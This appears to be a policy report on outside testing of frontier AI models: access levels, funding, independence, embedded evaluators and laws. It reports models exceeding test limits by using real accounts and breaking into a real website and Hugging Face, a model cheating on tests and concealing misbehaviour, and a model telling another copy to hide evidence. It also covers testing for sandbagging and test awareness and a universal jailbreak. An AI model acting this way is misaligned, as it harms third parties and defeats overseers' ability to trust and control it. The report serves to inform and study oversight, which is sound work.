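Developers also need a way to run tests without keeping the questions. Testers often want this because private tests lose their value if they leak into training data. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep what testers send or receive. OpenAI offers the same on request but told the Future of Life Institute that it is not always technically possible before release.

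The more access a developer gives outside testers, the more security it needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, is the fullest attempt to describe this relationship. The researchers held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project.

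They use three access levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier:

- **AL1, or black-box access:** testers send questions and see answers, with basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** testers also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, and may be able to retrain the model on their own data.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** testers can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the security design.

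The researchers then list the things an outsider might access and rate how much each contributes to various security risks. A "high" rating means the access is the main route to the harm, which an attacker would find much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The next table lists only the high ratings.

| What outsiders can reach | Access level | Risks rated high |
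|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | AL1–AL2 | Jailbreaks |
| The model's internals, to read | AL2–AL3 | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | AL2–AL3 | Tampering, jailbreaks, use of the model to cause real harm, access that outlasts the test |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | AL1–AL2 | None |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Rebuilding the model from its recipe, accidental exposure |
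| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen passwords and keys, access that outlasts the test |

Theft is the clearest example of how risk grows with access. A thief who can only query the model has to train an imitation on a great many of its outputs, a method called distillation. The researchers rate that risk medium. Someone who can read the weights can simply copy them. Letting outsiders change the model is riskier still, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user, whereas a jailbreak lasts for a single session.

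Hurel and colleagues also say who should put each protection in place. The developer is responsible for all the technical ones, including passwords that expire automatically and secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where a tester can work on the weights without being able to take them away. The developer and the tester share most of the procedural and contractual duties, such as security training, deleting data afterwards and reporting breaches promptly. So a developer needs security engineers before it can offer evaluators deeper access. This may partly explain why no company in the AI Safety Index reported letting outsiders retrain a model or inspect its weights, though companies may also just prefer to keep their weights secret.

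The ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers call them indicative. Most of their examples come from ordinary security failures. The example closest to an outside evaluation is from 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a file-sharing network. The matrix leaves out government testers and openly released models. Its summary is also slightly odd, because the researchers name question-and-answer access and evaluation results as the least risky overall, yet only settings have no high rating.

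### Computing budget and support

A model that works through long tasks needs software, which evaluators call a harness, to run commands, remember earlier steps and retry after errors. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so the tester has to build a good one or get help from the developer. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, as a harness.

The number of tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write during a test matters just as much. When UK AISI raised a model's allowance on simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have reported a noticeably safer model. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such scores as a lower bound.

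OpenAI gives its testers free credits, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that they give testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, up to a cap. This testing uses computing capacity that the company could be using to prepare its launch. A developer that rents all its computing by the hour would pay noticeably more, and one that has already promised its capacity to customers might have none to spare.

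This help makes testers somewhat less independent, because those who follow the developer's set-up guide may never look for a better set-up. But most of OpenAI's advice tends to make its models look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so it is hard to see as self-serving. The request that capability testers run at least one baseline through Codex is a partial exception, because it also makes OpenAI's own product the standard.

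### Keeping a test within bounds

The developer also needs to know what happens during outside tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests at two outside partners, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular. Both were testing with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which networks to attack and named some that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the wider internet. It found 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while trying to complete the exercise. The others involved another company's models. At Irregular, a configuration error left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. The fictional target shared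 its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site.

UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular paused its evaluations, informed those affected and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also said it would set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, incident reporting and when to stop a test.

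UK AISI told OpenAI about the events on 3 August, six days after detecting them. That is a long time if a company might need to change its model or warn others, and a contract could set a shorter deadline. Hurel and colleagues recommend such clauses, along with a check on the tester's security before access begins. Their matrix would not have identified the underlying problem because it covers attackers and human mistakes, and largely sets aside cases where the model does something its developer did not intend. A developer now needs people who can inspect a partner's test environment as well as its own.

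### Reading the results

METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how cheating can make a result hard to interpret. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model put code in its draft answers to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

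That is why METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon differ so much, and each is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's standard method gives the lowest estimate, and a developer without evaluation staff might have accepted it.

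METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which a company without good tests could not have provided.

METR did not focus on alignment, but it noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also shared incidents from its internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. I would put limited weight on that inference, which holds only if OpenAI shared what it found and if worse behaviour would be as easy to see. METR concedes much of this. It says that a future model with far fewer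 visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to evade detection, and that a test before release cannot show whether it has without deep access to internal systems.

OpenAI could share those incidents only because it monitors its models as its own staff use them. A developer without this monitoring would have had no incidents to share, and its model would have seemed to have fewer problems.

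Other distortions are common enough that OpenAI recommends checking for them every time. A model may refuse a task it could have done, or it may have seen the answer in its training data. Some tasks are broken and cannot be solved. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Someone at the developer has to decide how reassuring good behaviour is when the model shows signs of suspecting a test.

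### Fixes and publication

Developers need time to act on what outside testers find. OpenAI says UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests. It worked on every type of malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including over long exchanges. UK AISI could not verify the fix. A second round of testing needs more days, a stable version of the model and available testers, and a developer that has already announced its launch date is likely to have none of these.

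A developer also needs someone with the authority to stop a release. If nobody has to respond to a test result, the company will usually release the model for commercial reasons. The Future of Life Institute found weaknesses in this authority even at the companies that test most. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. One of the institute's reviewers judged xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding", partly because the company has not said who would decide.

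A developer needs quick, disciplined reviewers to clear outside testers' findings for publication. OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol text left METR free to publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then, and METR says it is reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks of sensitive technical details. But a cautious reviewer can almost always find a reason to cut. Outsiders need to know which version was tested, with what tools, for how long and at what cost, much of which only the developer can clear for release. A company with no one to make these judgements will find it easiest to publish nothing.

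### Which capacities go with outside testing

If in-house capacity matters this much, companies that have it should commission more outside tests. The table allows a rough check of this for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. It uses ownership as a guide to resources, but only a loose one, because a rich parent company may not give the developer's AI safety staff a large budget. The final column counts the outside testers named for each company's flagship model by June 2026.

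| Company | Home | Backing | Published framework | Safety staff | Testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Independent, with Amazon and Google among its investors | Yes | Several research teams | 1 |
| OpenAI | US | Independent, with Microsoft as a major shareholder | Yes | Several research teams | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a US owner | Alphabet | Yes | No survey answer, but a substantial research record | 3 |
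| Meta | US | Large listed company | Yes | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and a security team | 8 |
| xAI | US | Elon Musk's AI company | Yes | No evidence of a meaningful team | None |
| Alibaba | China | Large listed company | No | One team for its models, one for security | None |
| DeepSeek | China | The hedge fund High-Flyer | No | No survey reply | None |
| Z.ai | China | Smaller independent company | No | A "Safety Center" with more than 10 technical staff | None |
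| Mistral | France | Smaller independent company | No | No survey reply | None |

Money alone is a poor explanation for which developers name outside testers. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies and xAI has raised funds easily, but neither names any. Money may still be necessary, since none of the smaller companies names any either.

Alibaba and Z.ai both have safety teams, but having one doesn't guarantee testing. Z.ai describes its team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters, which is different work from specifying a test of whether a model could automate AI research. The kind of safety staff may matter more than the number, but only Z.ai gave a headcount, so the table doesn't have enough data to check this.

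A published framework is a better predictor of outside testing. Four of the five companies with a framework name outside testers, and none of the four without one do. If the four companies that name testers were drawn at random from the nine, all four would have a framework only 5 times in 126, or about 4% of the time. The exception is xAI, which has a framework and little else. Having both a framework and a safety team correctly predicts which of the nine companies name outside testers. This makes sense given the steps above, because the framework defines what to test and the staff can interpret the results.

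I would not rely on that fit, because with several characteristics and only nine companies, it is easy to find a combination that matches a known outcome. The five companies with frameworks are also the only five under American ownership, so we can't separate the effect of writing a framework from the effect of being American-owned. Replying to the institute's survey predicts equally well which companies name testers, since four of the five that replied name them and none of the others do. Google DeepMind's testers are known by name mainly because it replied, so some of the apparent difference in testing may be a difference in disclosure.

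A company might also write a framework because it already works with outside testers, or the same leaders might push for both. The institute's reviewers noticed that Meta, which was already rich, took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in leadership, and Meta has since done more external evaluation.

In-house capacity also doesn't explain how much external testing a company arranges. Anthropic has one of the most detailed frameworks and several safety teams, yet its list of external testers shrank from three for Opus 4.6 to one for Opus 4.7, then returned to three for the 5.2 models. Its capacity can't have collapsed and recovered within a year, so the release schedule and the testers' availability are more likely reasons. Meta's longer list may even partly reflect gaps in its expertise, since four of its eight partners helped with biosecurity.

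Companies also face different outside pressures. Business customers may ask for evidence of testing, and a company that talks publicly about catastrophic risk would look foolish if it let nobody check its models. Chinese developers answer to a regulator that requires security assessments before the public release of many AI services, so they may see less need to commission tests. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments, although it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, but its leaders have consistently played down those risks, which may be reason enough for it not to commission tests.

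## Who the evaluators are, who pays them and whom they test

Outside testing of the most capable models depends on about a dozen organisations, most of them small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. The table lists the main evaluators known to have worked with those developers.

| Evaluator | Legal form | What it mainly examines | Developers it has worked with |
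|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Autonomy, automated AI research, loss of control | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Model behaviour, quality of safety tests | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks | OpenAI, Meta |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Deception and scheming | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Irregular | Private company | Hacking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
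| Goodfire | Private company | What happens inside a model as it works | OpenAI |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Commercial consultancy | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards, biosecurity | Anthropic, Meta |
| Deloitte | Commercial professional-services firm | Biosecurity | Meta |
| UK AISI | Government body | Hacking, misalignment, safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| US CAISI | Government body | National security risks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |

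Much of the money is recent. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

Trained people are harder to find. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. This standard suits an audit of a whole company better than a test of one model's hacking ability, but no evaluator of METR's size could meet it at OpenAI or Google.

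Apollo Research became a for-profit company as it grew. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. In January 2026, it left the charity that had housed it as its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) cited quickly growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products. It now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents.

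Goodfire only partly fits the usual meaning of "evaluator". It studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of its work is therefore closer to supplementing OpenAI's research than to checking the company.

With so few suppliers, a single mistake can affect several developers. Irregular's misconfigured test let an OpenAI model reach a real website. ITPro also traced incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models to misconfigurations at the company.

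### How evaluators choose what to test

An evaluator with a few dozen staff has to turn work away, as METR did with GPT-5.5. METR and Apollo Research concentrate on extreme risks, which generally grow with a model's capabilities, so they prioritize the strongest models. Testing those models also helps them assess weaker ones. If METR finds that the best available model can't automate AI research, a model a year behind almost certainly can't either.

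That inference works only for capabilities. A weaker model can be easier to jailbreak than a stronger one, or more likely to deceive its users. When evaluators skip a developer, the public can still roughly estimate what its models can do, but learns almost nothing about their behaviour or safeguards.

Practical considerations also favour the same few companies. Each new relationship needs a contract, security checks and a way to access the unreleased model, and most of that work carries over to the next test. A long relationship also allows better comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, describes a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints (versions saved during training), which only OpenAI could supply.

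METR fits this pattern, since 12 of its 15 listed reports cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Apollo Research's partners in late 2024 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Amazon and Microsoft about to join. *About Apollo* describes evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025 and does not mention small ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar priority, with AAL-1 audits for frontier developers in general and, as a near-term goal, the deeper AAL-2 audits only for the companies closest to the state of the art.

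Commercial evaluators choose models for other reasons. Vals AI tests how useful models are in particular industries, and specialist firms sell red-teaming to start-ups that METR would probably never consider. But paying customers may be interested in things that have little to do with danger. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, complains that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Curi (2026) adds in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some current evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models.

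### Government tests without a commission

Governments sometimes test models without a request from the developer. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek alongside four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's weights are public, so CAISI, like METR, did not need the company's permission.

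DeepSeek therefore has a blank row in the AI Safety Index's record of outside testing, even though a government has tested its models in some detail. A count of developers that use outside testing should still exclude this test, because DeepSeek did nothing to arrange it.

CAISI could work directly with DeepSeek's weights, which is better access than private evaluators have to American companies. Its access was otherwise more limited. It could test only what DeepSeek had already released, so its findings could not delay the launch, and it had no access to DeepSeek's training data, staff or unreleased models. A Chinese developer that kept its weights private could avoid most of this scrutiny.

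The government also had an interest in the result. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the evaluation as evidence of American dominance in AI. That interest matters for what CAISI publishes, since the public got detailed results about a Chinese rival's weaknesses while most of what CAISI learns about American models under its agreements stays confidential. It doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, and the gap is too large for small choices in the test design to explain.

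### Who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator. Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluators directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, warned CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may stop getting work.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. They add that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically tilt findings towards what management wants. At Enron, the consulting fees were a bigger problem than the audit fee, because Andersen could lose them by auditing strictly.

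METR avoids this by refusing payment from the companies it tests. It took none from OpenAI for its investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an evaluator that developers don't pay still needs them to give it access. METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit that joined the investigation, acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this worry affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

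Evaluators also have personal ties to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the criticism about money but not the one about personal ties, which would be hard to avoid because the developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

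METR accepts free access and computing credits from developers. Credits are a smaller threat to its independence than fees, since an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but they give the developer some control over how thorough the test is. A developer could make a model look safer by providing too few tokens. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing its token allowance with its results.

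Some evaluators raise money from investors or sell other products. Apollo Research's sales of Watcher could make it less dependent on any one developer, but could also make it reluctant to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs for the product to work well. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research commits itself to actions that would help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. This is only a promise, but the danger is real, because a developer that pays for an evaluation can choose the least demanding evaluator.

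Pooled money would weaken the tie between an evaluator and any single developer. Koivula and Tlaie take their model from German boiler inspection. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that association grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. The closest recent example in AI is a trial of novices doing laboratory work, which the Frontier Model Forum co-funded. Developers run the Forum, so pooling protected the researchers from the displeasure of one company but not of the whole industry.

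Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, so they face political rather than commercial pressure. As Transformer complained, a company has no obligation to act on the testers' findings, and OpenAI did not have to wait for UK AISI to verify its fix to GPT-5.5.

Whoever pays, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and audit jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Few people are qualified to do audits, and the cooling-off periods would shrink that pool further by temporarily excluding people with recent experience of frontier models.

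### Embedded evaluators and the choice of Accenture

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research made the case for them in September 2026, arguing that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still evaluating them internally.

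The investigation of that incident also showed that a short visit achieves little. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

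On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

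Critics worried that evaluators who work in the same office as employees would come to share their views. Chiodo pictured them going to staff drinks on Friday nights and making friends whom they would then have to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet Chiodo said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access is hard to give without some risk of friendship. Limited terms and rotating staff might reduce the risk.

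Embedding evaluators in AI laboratories may also skew their results. Transluce found in August that frontier models tended to give more cautious answers, and to reason longer and more critically, when they believed they were talking to laboratory employees. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator whom the model takes for a member of staff may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

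On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is far more than METR has raised, though it is an expectation rather than a contract price. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture may do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would cover its own costs.

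Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code, its coding agent. The two companies also planned to invest in a centre at Accenture to design products built on Claude. Accenture therefore makes money when clients adopt the models that Faculty is to evaluate, and a damaging report could reduce its sales.

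Accenture still has advantages as an evaluator. It can hire on a scale that no non-profit can match, and Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the tests. A large consultancy would also survive losing one client, unlike a start-up with two customers. These advantages don't remove the conflict of interest, which is much like Arthur Andersen's. The conflict would be less serious if Faculty's reports came alongside those of an evaluator with nothing to sell, as Anthropic seems to intend.

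On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Under the letter's minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators. The evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them" or accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

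Accenture clearly fails the commercial business condition. It appears to meet the ownership condition, and nothing in the announcement suggests that its payment depends on its findings. The signatories did not forbid developers to pay evaluators, so direct funding alone would not disqualify Faculty. They also asked for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed by October.

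### The argument over publication

Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, according to one of those people, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

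Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that it usually redacted confidential information. Evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

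If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, the organisation with the largest commercial interest in Anthropic's success would also be the one whose reports Anthropic can approve. This may not be the final arrangement, because Anthropic said in September that the details of what evaluators could see and how they would report were still being worked out.

The companies also discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from embedding at two developers at once. The second idea would protect secrets, but it would have serious drawbacks because there are so few evaluators. METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would lose the comparisons between companies that made its study of four developers useful. Assigning separate people to each company might be enough to protect secrets.

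### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. The Associated Press quoted the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three disputed this. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. He said that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

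The two accounts may describe the same events. Someone whose job is to give information to investigators can easily disagree with an employer about what to share and through which channel. The company may see a breach of information policy, while the employee sees punishment for helping an investigation. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules that applied to them to decide between these accounts.

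The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him privately they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. METR and Redwood got their fuller set of transcripts by noticing gaps and asking, and such requests go better when staff feel safe answering them. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts.

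### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, and *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (Infobae, 2026) adds details about scope. Reinforcement learning, mentioned in METR's row, is training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success.

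| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and separately whether OpenAI's monitors recognise such behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the scope of the monitoring study was still under discussion |
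| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient, and in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide on releases | Access to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. The accord includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters noted that the accord did not specify how such reviews should work. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly met that commitment, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, which the announcement did not mention.

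The limits are clearest in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's researchers can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but they may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

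Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions described in the article largely match those that Apollo has published.

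OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards explains why the terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of what OpenAI had promised two months earlier.

Apollo had argued at the end of September that meaningful testing required the same level of access as an employee. METR had proposed something similar in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than that proposal. Both evaluators signed anyway. They may have judged, probably correctly, that a restricted look at OpenAI's training was better than none, but their signing also suggests that OpenAI had more bargaining power.

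Apollo has better terms than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under an agreement that let OpenAI block some conclusions. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, and can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said. Readers of the two reports should therefore be able to see where evidence is missing.

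Goodfire's independence is the hardest to defend. According to Mowshowitz, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives but thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a model during training would be a poor choice to judge the result.

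## Laws and pledges that call for outside assessment, and whom they cover

In November, OpenAI and its outside assessors negotiated what the assessors could see or publish because no binding rule settled it. Legislators have started to write such rules, and governments have collected pledges, but these measures put very different amounts of pressure on a company. A duty to test requires the company to bring in an outsider, while a duty to disclose requires it only to report whether it did, so it can lawfully report that it used no outside assessor. A pledge is a public promise, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

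The table is current as of early December 2026. The laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) in the American laws and a tenth of that in the European one.

| Rule | Status | Who falls under it | What it requires | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act in force; signing the code is optional | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, tests by independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
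| California SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed | Same thresholds | Similar disclosure | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Same thresholds | Similar disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
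| California SB 813 | Signed | Assessors that want state designation | Nothing from AI companies | State criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | Anyone selling audits of compliance with state law on AI | Registration and independence rules | January 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly audit; for the largest, continuous assessment by a licensed body | About a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |
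| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Hiring an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | None |

### The European code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards, but it does not require outsiders to do this work. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a recognised way to show compliance, does call for outside testing. Companies that do not sign the code must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

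Signatories of the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks they have reason to consider acceptable. They must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so it will usually be one of their own models or a well-documented open one. They can also skip outside evaluation if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't exempt small firms from these requirements, but they can ask the Commission's AI Office for support.

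The reference-model exception suits minor updates better than new flagship models, which usually outperform earlier models. The search exception could matter more, because evaluators are so scarce that a lesser-known developer could fail to find one and comply with the code without any outside test.

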